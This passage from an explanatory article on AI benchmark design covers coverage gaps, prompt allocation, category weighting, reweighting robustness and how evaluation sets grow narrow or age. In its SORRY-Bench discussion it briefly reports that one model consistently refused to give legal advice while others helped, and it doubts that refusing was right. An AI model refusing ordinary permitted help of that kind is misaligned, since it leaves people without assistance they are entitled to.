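The user data has limits too. Half of the questions come from ClimateQ&A, a specialised assistant used by the French public, and people who let researchers see their chats may not be typical. The finding on topics still seems fairly solid, because the three sources had very similar mixes of topics (similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions).

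Liu and colleagues recommend drawing benchmark material from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose mix of topics is close to that of users' questions. This would improve topic coverage, but a designer could easily use the reports to write more fact-lookup questions, so intent and form need their own quotas.

### Finding gaps without a list of categories

All these comparisons start from a list of categories, and a gap in the list is also a gap in the results. Some methods try to avoid this by looking for missing concepts inside a language model. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as recipe timings,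 and a language model writes a label for it. The method then works as follows:

1. The model reads every item in a benchmark, and the autoencoder records how strongly each feature responds.
2. For each item, the researchers average the responses over the text, so that long items don't dominate.
3. They add up each feature's responses across the benchmark and divide by the average total for all features. A result of 1 means that the concept gets average attention.
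4. They average these results over several benchmarks and call a concept missing if the figure is close to zero.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the model, a group of ten benchmarks lacked 314 concepts, about 1% of the total. The missing concepts included "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". One of the best-covered concepts was discussion of English Premier League football, particularly the Manchester teams.

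Some of the method's findings are easy to check. It found that SWE-Bench, which tests models on software repairs, has very little about compilers or computer security, and none of the 12 projects behind the benchmark is about either. It also found that MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, omits the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis. A designer might not have thought to list any of these topics.

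The method can't detect concepts that the model lacks, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. The number of missing concepts also depends on how finely the autoencoder divides them. The autoencoder for Llama has 2.8 times as many concepts as the one for Gemma 2 2B, and the two gave similar themes but didn't match concept by concept. The method still relies on human or machine judgement to decide which missing concepts matter, since a maths benchmark doesn't need to cover football. The researchers used another language model for this.

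A more basic problem is that a prompt can test a concept that doesn't appear in its wording. "Will I win my court case?" is a good test of whether a model explains that it needs more information, but that idea doesn't appear in the question. Some of the missing concepts describe the assistant's own behaviour, and they may be missing partly because the method analyses the benchmark's questions rather than the answers they call for.

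### What embeddings can and can't measure

Designers can measure coverage with less effort by using the embeddings they use for clustering. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced a measure of how well generated samples cover the variety in real ones. A designer can adapt it to prompts by treating logged prompts as the real samples and benchmark prompts as the generated ones. Each logged prompt's neighbourhood extends to the nearest other logged prompt, or to the fifth-nearest if the designer wants larger neighbourhoods. Coverage is the share of logged prompts with at least one benchmark prompt in their neighbourhood.

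Coverage is the share of logged prompts with at least one benchmark prompt in their neighbourhood, which extends to the nearest other logged prompt. For example, five logged prompts might lie at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 12 on a line where distance represents difference in meaning. Benchmark prompts at 0.5 and 1.5 fall in the neighbourhoods of the first three, so coverage is 60%. Adding a hundred more around 1 would leave it at 60%, but adding one at 11 would raise it to 100%. The measure can overstate coverage of unusual requests, because a logged prompt far from all others has a large neighbourhood and a benchmark prompt about something rather different can count as covering it.

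*CoverSynth* instead clusters the documents in a collection and reports the share of clusters that no test question covers. Like the neighbourhood method, it compares the test set with something external, which is essential for finding gaps.

Diversity measures usually depend only on the prompts in the set, so they can't show that a whole kind of prompt is missing. They can also give conflicting results. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items. They separately varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how much the categories differed. Several measures did better than the most popular one, which is the average distance between pairs of items. Graph Entropy did best overall.

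The average distance between prompts can make a set with fewer topics look more diverse. Suppose a large prompt set is split evenly between two topics that are two units apart, and the prompts within each topic are nearly identical. Two randomly chosen prompts have a 50% chance of being from different topics, so the average distance is about 1.0. If another set is split evenly among ten such topics, each one unit from the others, that chance rises to 90%, but the average distance is only about 0.9.

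*Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) uses embeddings to choose a subset of a benchmark in which no two prompts are too similar. This leaves fewer prompts in over-represented areas, but it can't add kinds of prompt that the original benchmark lacked.

Embeddings can also make a reworded prompt look like a new kind of prompt. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that even light rewording of maths solutions, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, pushed solutions that used the same method further apart than solutions that used different methods. The opposite error also occurred. Correct solutions to a problem share much of their text, which can hide the few lines where the methods differ.

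The study didn't test prompts, but similar mistakes seem likely. "A horse with a rider" and "a horse without a rider" differ by only a few letters, yet only the second tests negation. An embedding may place the two so close that either one appears to cover both.

### Whether filling every cell is enough

A benchmark with prompts in every cell of its taxonomy covers the field only if the list of cells is complete, the prompts that could go in each cell are much alike, and a few prompts are enough to test each cell.

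It is hard to tell from a taxonomy alone whether it is complete. The safety benchmark HarmBench could have prompts in every one of its categories and still have none on automated decision-making. A taxonomy can also lack a whole dimension, for example if it classifies climate questions by topic but not by what people want to do with the answers.

A designer can check a taxonomy's coverage by drawing new prompts at random from the target population and seeing whether each one fits a category. If all of 300 prompts fit, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts in the population fall outside the taxonomy. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers typical use, but weaker evidence that it covers rare and dangerous requests.

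There is good evidence that prompts in the same cell can be very different. The climate questions differed in intent and form within a single topic. The 16 benchmark tasks in Ye and colleagues' most common pair ask only for a short answer or explanation, while users wanted full documents. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, nine of the 21 benchmarks for the activity "Assisting and Caring for Others" are versions or offshoots of MMLU. A model could do well on a multiple-choice exam without being good at reassuring a frightened patient.

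The more a cell varies, the more prompts it needs. Suppose one kind of request makes up 10% of a cell. Five randomly chosen prompts will miss it 59% of the time, and the designer would need 29 to have a 95% chance of including it. Even in a uniform cell, a system that passes five out of five random prompts could plausibly fail up to 45% of such prompts. Zhang and Kanayet deal with this by assessing coverage separately from volume, which is whether each segment has enough prompts for a precise result. A designer could similarly report two coverage figures, one for segments with any prompts and one for segments with enough to support a score.

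Filling more cells also doesn't always add much new information about models. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, estimated how many independent things a group of benchmarks measures:

d = k² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

k is the number of benchmarks, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in scores lies in one independent direction. If two benchmarks always rise and fall together, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so d is 4/4 = 1. If they are unrelated, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, so d is 4/2 = 2.

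For 12 well-known text benchmarks, d was 2.1 across 295 models and 4.8 among the better half of those models. A more varied group of 31 benchmarks, which included coding, images and writing, had a d of 7.1. A suite with 12 filled categories may therefore distinguish models in only about five ways.

This doesn't justify dropping the other seven, because correlations between scores depend on the models in the sample. A future model could be good at medicine and bad at law, even if today's models tend to be good or bad at both. Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, a different model ranked first in each group. Some of these differences are expected because many of the top models had similar scores, but the choice of benchmarks clearly affected which model ranked first.

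## Balance: how many prompts per category, and what weight

The designer of a benchmark has to decide how many prompts each category should have and how much its result should count. In a plain average over all prompts, each category is weighted by its number of prompts, so choosing the numbers also sets the weights.

To separate the two decisions, the evaluator can average the results within each category first and then combine the averages:

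S = Σₖ Wₖ · mₖ

Here mₖ is the system's mean score in category k, Wₖ is the category's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A category can then have half of the prompts and a tenth of the weight, or the reverse. The weights determine what the score means, while the number of prompts affects how precise it is:

Var(S) = Σₖ Wₖ² · σₖ² / nₖ

where nₖ is the number of prompts in the category and σₖ is the standard deviation of their scores, or how much results vary from prompt to prompt. For pass-or-fail prompts with pass rate p, σ² is p(1 − p). The square root of the variance is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors either way is the usual 95% margin. The formula treats the prompts in each category as independent random draws, so near-copies make the true margin wider.

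### Dividing up a fixed number of prompts

There are three standard ways to divide n prompts among K categories:

- *Equal allocation* gives each category n/K prompts.
- *Proportional allocation* gives category k a share equal to its weight, or nWₖ prompts.
- *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes each category's share proportional to Wₖσₖ. Categories get more prompts if they count for more or if their results vary more.

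For a fixed number of prompts, Neyman allocation gives the smallest possible variance for the overall score, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes. The gain can be small, though. Suppose the designer of the cookery benchmark described earlier can afford 400 prompts and weights the categories by use. With some invented pass rates, the three plans look like this:

| | Weight | Pass rate | Equal | Proportional | Neyman |
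|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 60% | 95% | 100 | 240 | 174 |
| Substitutions | 25% | 80% | 100 | 100 | 133 |
| Food safety | 13% | 70% | 100 | 52 | 80 |
| Allergies | 2% | 50% | 100 | 8 | 13 |
| **Margin on overall score** | | | ±3.4 points | ±3.1 points | ±2.9 points |
| **Margin on allergies** | | | ±10 points | ±35 points | ±27 points |

Compared with equal allocation, Neyman allocation narrows the margin of error on the overall score by only half a point and makes the margin for allergies much wider. Equal allocation is usually the better choice for a designer who plans to report category scores, even though its overall margin is slightly wider.

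Neyman allocation also requires the designer to know how much results vary in each category before running the test. A small pilot can provide an estimate, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that noise in the pilot can make the method less efficient than a balanced split. For example, a system that passes 80% of the prompts in a category has about a one-in-three chance of passing every prompt in a five-prompt pilot. If it does, the estimated variation is zero and the formula gives that category no prompts. The best split for one system may also be poor for another.

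Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used a smaller, cheaper model in place of a pilot. They had it answer every prompt ten times, sorted the prompts into five groups by how much its answers differed in meaning, and sampled more heavily from the groups with more varied answers. Compared with random sampling, this cut the average squared error by up to 28% and saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget.

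The method succeeded partly because it limited how much sampling rates could differ between groups. Liu and colleagues added 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate could be more than 1.67 times another's. They used only benchmarks with checkable answers, and the savings could be different for essays or pictures.

### What thin categories cost

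At a 50% pass rate, the margin of error is about 31 points either way with ten prompts and about 10 with a hundred. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

These figures rely on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly for small samples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) repeats a warning from other researchers that such methods can mislead even with a few hundred prompts. If a system passes nine out of ten prompts, the approximation gives a range of 71% to 109%, although a pass rate can't exceed 100%. An exact calculation gives about 55% to nearly 100%.

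### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 50 on writing, while model B scores 70 and 65. If coding has weight w, A leads when

90w + 50(1 − w) > 70w + 65(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 15/35, or about 43%. With equal weights, A wins by 70 to 67.5. If coding counts for only 30%, B wins by 66.5 to 62. A software company and a publisher could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

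Weights can't change the winner if one model leads in every category, so that is worth checking before arguing about weights. The 43% threshold is only an estimate. If A's true lead on coding were 10 points instead of 20, the threshold would be 60%.

### Equal weight

Equal weight is a natural choice when the designer has no good reason to count one category more than another, especially if older prompt sets have neglected some categories. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models refuse unsafe requests. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the prompts from ten older datasets into 44 topics, and found over three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. A plain average over those prompts would mostly hide a model's failures on self-harm, yet Xie and colleagues argue that failures on neglected topics can be just as severe as failures on common ones.

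The researchers' own set has 440 prompts, ten for each topic. Many topics didn't have enough usable prompts, so they wrote new ones. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to older prompts.

Ten prompts on each of 44 topics are enough to estimate an overall refusal rate, with a margin of error of at most about five points, but ten is a small sample for any single topic. Suppose a model had a 50% chance of refusing any request, whatever the topic. By luck alone, it would probably refuse at least eight out of ten requests on two or three topics, and at most two out of ten on another two or three. Xie and colleagues also reworded every prompt in 20 ways, but these near-copies add little information about each topic.

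The main objection to equal weighting is that it is still a judgement about importance. Legal advice is one of the 44 topics, so an equal average counts it as much as self-harm. Of more than 50 models tested, only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused to give legal advice, and it isn't clear that the others were wrong to help. Xie and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that users ignore topics they consider acceptable.

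Under equal weighting, a category's share of the score also depends on how finely the designer divides it. Splitting fraud into five topics, such as tax fraud and insurance fraud, would raise its share from 2.3% to 10.4%. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) measured a similar effect in a collection of benchmarks. Adding third-party repeats of 13 benchmarks raised their share of the weight from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting. With a method that accounts for overlap between benchmarks, the share rose only from 33.7% to 35.9%.

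### Weight by use

If the score should predict how well a system handles typical requests, common requests should count for more. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach for part of its set of 4,000 image prompts. Half of the 4,000 are for general images and half for images that contain text, with equal numbers in Chinese and English.

The 16 categories of general images are based on real traffic. Portraits make up 19.7% of the Chinese prompts because Chinese users often request them, while no category exceeds 11% of the English prompts. Each category has a minimum number of prompts so that results for rare categories are reasonably stable.

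One of the benchmark's scores is based on 2 to 20 yes/no questions about each image. Liang and colleagues convert the answers into a score from 0 to 1 for each prompt, then average these scores. Each prompt counts equally, however many questions it has, so a category's weight depends on its number of prompts. The minimum number of prompts per category may therefore give rare categories more weight than their traffic justifies. The researchers could avoid this by keeping the minimum and weighting each category's average by its traffic.

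Even then, the score wouldn't measure how often ordinary users get a good picture, because only the prompts' subjects follow real use. The designers deliberately made the set difficult, and 57.3% of the general prompts are in the top two of five difficulty levels.

Weighting by use can also hide rare but serious failures. A cooking assistant that gets every allergy question wrong would lose only two points out of 100 if those questions had a weight of 2%.

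Another problem is that use changes when the model does. Suppose an old model scores 90 on simple requests and 40 on hard ones, and 60% of requests are simple, so its average is 70. A new model scores 92 and 55, so it would average 77.2 on the same mix. But people notice the improvement and start making more hard requests, until 70% of requests are hard. The new model's average is then 66.1, lower than the old model's 70, even though it is better at both kinds.

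*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) splits such a change into two parts. In this example, the new model gains 7.2 points on the old prompts and loses 11.1 points because the mix changed. The paper finds that a benchmark using the old prompts and a live test with users will rank the same model higher if the gain on the old prompts is large enough or the mix changes little. It therefore makes sense to compare models using the same weights, and to rescore older models whenever the weights change.

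### Weight by stakes

A designer can instead give more weight to categories where the quality of the answer matters more. One measure of this is economic value. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, used it to choose occupations:

1. They selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. They looked for occupations that are mostly digital, meaning that GPT-4o classified at least 60% of the work as digital. Tasks counted for more in this percentage if they were more relevant, important or frequent.
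3. They picked the five digital occupations in each sector that contribute most to total wages, for a final list of 44.

The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation and the public set has five, so a plain average over the tasks gives every occupation the same weight, however many people work in it. Economic value affects which occupations are included but not how much each one counts.

Weighting each task by its value would give a very different score. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this value by multiplying the time a professional needs by the median hourly wage. Values in the public set range from $12.59 to $4,114.20, so the most valuable task would have about 327 times the weight of the least valuable.

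Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, reweighted the public tasks to study how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. Their weight for each occupation is

w = sector's share of GDP × occupation's share of the sector's tested workforce

They rescaled the GDP shares so that the nine sectors add up to 100%. They left wages out of the weights because the value of each task already includes them. These are some of the resulting weights:

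| Group | Occupations | If occupations count equally | Weight by GDP and employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 8 | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Management | 7 | 15.9% | 19.7% |
| Arts, design, entertainment and media | 5 | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Computer and mathematical | 1 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Legal | 1 | 2.3% | 1.5% |

The change is fairly modest. About 12% of the total weight moves between the 13 groups. If a system did 30 points better in the groups that gain weight than in those that lose it, its score would rise by about 3.6 points. Changes in weight within groups could add to this or offset it.

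The weights also depend on which occupations the benchmark includes, because the formula divides each sector's GDP among only those occupations. For example, the single legal occupation has about 750,000 workers and a weight of 1.45%, while the one in community and social service has about 380,000 workers and a weight of 3.82%.

Economic value is also a poor guide to harm. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. A win rate counts such a failure the same as a loss to a slightly better human report. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis excludes the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

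A designer could account for harm by multiplying each category's share of use by the harm a failure would cause, but that harm is hard to estimate. If a wrong answer about allergies is ten times as harmful as any other wrong answer, the allergy category's weight rises from 2% to 17%. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the weight rises to 67%. It is probably better to report such a category separately and require a minimum score, so that excellent recipes can't make up for dangerous allergy advice.

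### How much reweighting changes results

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tried different ways of weighting the prompts in four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models on each. Some of the weights came from clusters of prompts that the same models tended to pass or fail. These weights moved models by up to five places in the rankings.

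The researchers also drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the individual prompts. Scores moved by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on the fourth, which tests summarisation. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the top two models changed places in about half of the random weightings.

Much of the 10% found with random weights is probably ordinary sampling error. Statisticians use the same kind of weights to estimate that error, in a method called the Bayesian bootstrap. With 1,200 pass-or-fail prompts and a 50% pass rate, random weights typically move a score by about 1.4 points, and the most extreme of 100,000 draws would move it by about six points in either direction. The top two models on ANLI were therefore probably almost tied. Random weights also don't represent what any particular group of users wants.

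*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a more realistic test. It introduced BenchHub, a collection of questions from 54 benchmarks with labels for subject, skill and other properties. The researchers drew 100 sets of 1,000 questions in each of four ways: at random, stratified by subject, and with the subject mixes of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They then compared the scores of 15 open models:

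| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between a model's highest and lowest score | 3.39 points | 4.95 points |
| Largest difference for any model | 4.95 points | 7.25 points |

These shifts matter mainly for models that are already close. Rankings differ more between individual subjects, and 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science and art and sports. The researchers also built a set for choosing a legal chatbot, using legal questions that require reasoning and free-form answers. The model that came second on a general stratified set came first on this one.

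Work tasks provide similar evidence. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 500 random public requests and on 143 work activities with 50 requests each. gpt-oss-120b tied for first on the random requests but had a clear lead across the work activities. That difference may be partly due to the larger sample (7,150 prompts instead of 500), and the general pattern of results was similar.

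If users need different weights, one solution is to let them choose. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 LMArena (now Arena) votes on 53 language models. About 30% of the prompts were about software or AI, so the overall ranking gives a lot of weight to what developers want.

The order of the models depended on the category, as it did in Arena's category rankings for image generators. The correlation with the overall ranking was over 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

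Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users select categories, adjust their weights, read sample prompts and watch the ranking change. A company making a tutoring app, for example, could drop software prompts and give more weight to prompts that ask for explanations suited to teenagers. Interviews with ten people suggest that the interface makes rankings easier to understand, but they don't show that people choose better models with it.

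An evaluator can also easily keep changing the weights until a favourite wins. Writing down the weights before looking at the results would help prevent this. An evaluator who publishes a ranking can also report how far the weights could move before the winner changes, like the 43% in the coding example.

Changing the category weights can't correct for how people vote. On maths prompts where one model's answer was right and the other's was wrong, LMArena's users chose the right answer only 74% of the time. Giving maths more weight therefore partly rewards models whose explanations people like.

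### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting works badly when a category has very few prompts. Among images uploaded to Copilot, for example, the supply-to-demand ratio for code generation paired with recognition was 0.09, so each of the pair's three benchmark tasks would have to count about 11 times as much to match the pair's share of real use. A lucky pass on one of them would then raise the overall score as much as about 11 passes on tasks of ordinary weight.

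Reweighting can't help at all when a category has no prompts, because there is no average to multiply by the weight. Evaluators can drop the category and rescale the other weights to add up to 1, but this assumes that the system would do as well on the missing prompts as on the rest. If the missing category should have weight W and the system scores S on everything else, its true score could be anywhere from

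(1 − W)S to (1 − W)S + W

Suppose a system scores 90% on every category tested, but one category is missing. If the missing category has a weight of 2%, the system's overall score could be anywhere from 88.2% to 90.2%. If the weight is 17%, the range is 74.7% to 91.7%. The same gap can therefore matter much more when the designer weights categories by stakes rather than by use.

GDPval has this problem as a measure of the whole economy. Its 44 occupations are under 5% of those in the US and exclude manual work. Zeinali and colleagues' weights make its average more representative of digital work in the nine sectors, but they can't show how useful AI would be to a plumber.

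Collecting more real requests can fill only some of the gaps. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests related to 2,087 work activities and found at least 50 suitable requests for only 143 of them, or 6.9%. The paper estimates that a much more expensive search of the same data would raise that share to at most 38.6%.

For the remaining activities, they had a language model play a worker and write new prompts. They checked this method on 20 activities that also had real requests. The two kinds of prompt gave somewhat similar rankings of the models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The generated prompts are an imperfect substitute for real ones, but they provide some evidence about the missing categories, which would otherwise require an assumption.

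## How evaluation sets become narrow, and how to tell

An evaluation set is narrow when conclusions drawn from it don't hold for other prompts from the population it is said to represent. Suppose a designer tests image generators on 300 prompts that each ask for two to seven objects. The set may be a fine test of counting up to seven. But it is narrow if the designer publishes the result as a general ranking of image generators, because a generator can count well and still draw bad faces.

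How much a narrow evaluation set matters also depends on the conclusion drawn from it. If every model scores ten points lower on fresh prompts but the order stays the same, a ranking based on the old set still holds, but a claim that the best model succeeds 90% of the time would be too high.

### Gecko: two prompt sets with different leaders

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared four image generators on two sets of about 1,000 prompts each:

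- *The resampled set* draws on ten older datasets. Software tagged each prompt with the skills it tests, and the researchers sampled to get a better spread of skills than an earlier benchmark based on the same datasets. They also dropped that benchmark's limit of 200 characters.
- *The skills set* starts from 12 skills, such as counting and text rendering, divided into 36 sub-skills. A language model wrote most of the prompts and people checked them. The sub-skills of text rendering include gibberish, with prompts such as graffiti saying "fluff floop floof!"

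People rated the images in four ways. They rated how well each word of the prompt came through, gave an overall rating, answered questions about the image's contents, and compared pairs of images side by side. These are the average ratings for the first three methods, where 1 is a perfect match:

| | Resampled: words | Resampled: overall | Resampled: questions | Skills: words | Skills: overall | Skills: questions |
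|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SDXL** | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| **Muse** | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| **Imagen** | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| **SD1.5** | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

SDXL has the highest average on the resampled set by all three methods, and Muse has the highest on the skills set. But in the researchers' significance tests, SDXL and Muse performed similarly on the resampled set, where Muse was significantly worse in only two of its 12 comparisons. The researchers judged Muse the best model overall. The change in the top-scoring model is therefore weaker evidence of narrowness than it appears from the averages.

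The results for SD1.5, the oldest of the four, are more convincing. Its word rating was almost level with the leader's on the resampled set but far below the other three models' on the skills set. With about 1,000 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.01, so chance can't explain a fall from 0.86 to 0.61. But SD1.5 came last on both sets when rated with the questions, so the resampled set hid its weakness only under some rating methods.

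Some of the disagreement between methods came from prompts that are hard to judge, such as "a futuristic sculpture". The researchers also compared the methods using only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed, 531 from the resampled set and 725 from the skills set. All the methods ranked the models consistently on the skills set but still disagreed on the resampled one.

Neither set is a random sample of what users ask for. The experiment is good evidence that a conclusion can depend on the prompts, but it can't show which set better predicts everyday use.

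### Leaving out what is hard to score

Designers may avoid prompts whose outputs are hard to score. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, looked for this kind of gap using a survey of Danish workers and data on over four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude. They took the 100 most common work tasks, which made up just over half of all use, and labelled each with one or more of six capabilities. Then they looked for widely used benchmarks of each capability:

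| Capability | Share of use among the top 100 tasks | Benchmark found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | no |
| Generation | 25.5% | yes |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | yes |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | yes |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | no |

Software can check whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether a model has improved the tone of an email. Miller and Tang think this helps to explain why benchmarks favour technical tasks. It can't be the whole explanation, because data structuring also lacks a benchmark, even though some of its tasks, such as converting references from one citation style to another, are easy to check.

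The gap in reviewing work is also probably smaller than it looks. Correcting errors in software counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work, but each benchmark could count towards only one capability, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, was counted as technical assistance. The clearest gap is in reviewing writing.

A gap like this makes a set narrow only if filling it would change the conclusion. The study didn't test models on reviewing, so the best models at technical tasks might also be the best at reviewing. A designer would need to write some reviewing prompts to find out.

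### Filtering for hard prompts

A filter for difficulty can change the mix of subjects without anyone intending it. In *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts in the first version of Arena-Hard by category and found too many about coding. They attribute the excess to BenchBuilder's filter for hard prompts, which favours specific, technical requests.

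The researchers built a stratified alternative with 1,573 prompts in 14 categories: five subjects, eight languages and a general category.

1. They labelled a small number of prompts by hand.
2. A program turned a larger collection into embeddings and gave each prompt a category based on the 40 nearest labelled prompts. Uncertain cases went into the general category.
3. They sampled 100 prompts from each category and removed the bad ones by hand.
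4. They added prompts to any category left with fewer than about 90 to 100.

The stratified set gives law and medicine far more prompts than Arena-Hard does. The evidence that it also ranks models better is thin. In a test on ten models, it confidently separated 84% of the 45 model pairs, compared with 80% for Arena-Hard, a difference of two pairs. Its results also matched the preferences of Chatbot Arena's voters on four more pairs than Arena-Hard's did.

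Raju and colleagues also report a rank correlation with the voters of 0.915 for their stratified set and 0.187 for Arena-Hard. The second figure looks wrong. The agreement figure for Arena-Hard implies that the two rankings of ten models put 34 of the 45 pairs in the same order, so their correlation must be at least 0.33. The high correlation for the stratified set appeared with only one of the four judges they tried.

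Removing the skew doesn't make the set representative either. Most of the real Chatbot Arena conversations the researchers classified were general chat, which gets only one of the 14 categories. The stratified set is better suited to comparing models on law or Hungarian than to predicting which model most users will prefer.

### Repeating similar prompts

Near-copies can make a set narrow by giving one skill too much weight. Suppose 40 of 100 science prompts are variations on the same chemistry problem. Model A passes 90% of those and 50% of the rest, while model B passes 60% and 65%. Overall, A leads by 66% to 63%. If the set kept only ten of the chemistry prompts and all of the others, B would lead by 64% to 56%.

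SELECTOR, a method from 2022, addresses this problem for tests of optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a numerical problem. *Consistent and Distinctive*, the study that thins out prompts with similar embeddings, extends the method to language models. The researchers tried many versions of it on four benchmarks, using existing scores for 66 models.

Removing similar prompts usually made little difference to the rankings. One moderate setting cut 37% to 45% of the prompts, and the new rankings still had an average correlation of 0.992 with the originals. These benchmarks may contain many similar prompts, but the repetition evidently wasn't distorting the rankings much.

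The exception was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that test whether models follow exact instructions. Its average correlation was about 0.92, and the researchers suggest that the new ranking may correct a bias in the full set. That is possible, but the low correlations came mostly from the harshest settings, which removed around 90% of the prompts and left an average of about 70. With so few prompts, models with similar scores can swap ranks by chance. A designer who uses this method should compare the result with random subsets of the same size.

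Embeddings may also be a poor guide to repetition in IFEval, because they can miss small differences in wording, such as a ban on commas.

### Tuning to published categories

Once a benchmark's categories are public, developers can train for them and raise their scores even if the prompts stay secret. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) compares this with coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes the test worse at predicting how they do on other tasks.

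IFEval is a good example of a narrow evaluation set because it has only 25 kinds of instruction, all of which software can check. By 2025 many leading models scored over 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 other kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

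The researchers conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned its particular instructions rather than the general skill. At least one developer had trained on IFEval's kinds of constraint. Nvidia's technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes training data that combines instructions with these constraints. But the gap in scores exaggerates the overfitting, because the researchers chose challenging instructions for IFBench, and even a model with no special training would probably do worse on it than on IFEval.

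Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a small model on 29 kinds of instruction that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, then added between 5 and 25 kinds from IFEval. The model did best on IFEval when its training included all 25, but adding them had less effect on its IFBench score.

The benefit of training can be limited to part of a category. Models trained on different ranges from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently scored lower than models trained on the same ranges as the test.

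A higher score on one benchmark can come with worse performance elsewhere. Training on exact instructions raised one model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. Such a model may respond to a request for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word by following the rule but writing a poor recipe.

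Something similar can happen with prompts from a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) trained three versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on Arena-Hard. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with another model, and the version with the most Arena data won 49.9%. The researchers suggest that the gains were highly specific to this kind of prompt. Training on real requests is a sensible way to improve a product, and it makes the benchmark misleading only to the extent that Arena's users want different things from the people the score is meant to describe.

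### Ageing

A prompt set can become narrow without changing, because models improve, their outputs start to look different and people find new uses for them.

The best image generators now score near the maximum on GenEval, a test from 2023, but its automatic scorer can be inaccurate for newer models. The scorer uses an object detector trained on everyday photographs. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgements of eight generators and found that the scorer was within about three points of the human scores for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025.

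An error this large was harmful because it affected some models more than others. The scorer rated a model called Bagel above Gemini, 78.8% to 75.4%, while people rated Gemini higher, 93.1% to 87.7%. Someone choosing between them by the published score in 2025 would have picked the model that people rated lower.

More recent work supports this. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 recheck images that GenEval's scorer had failed, and found disagreements between the two in every prompt category. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an image generator, leaves GenEval out of its main evaluation because GenEval's scores differ so much from human preferences.

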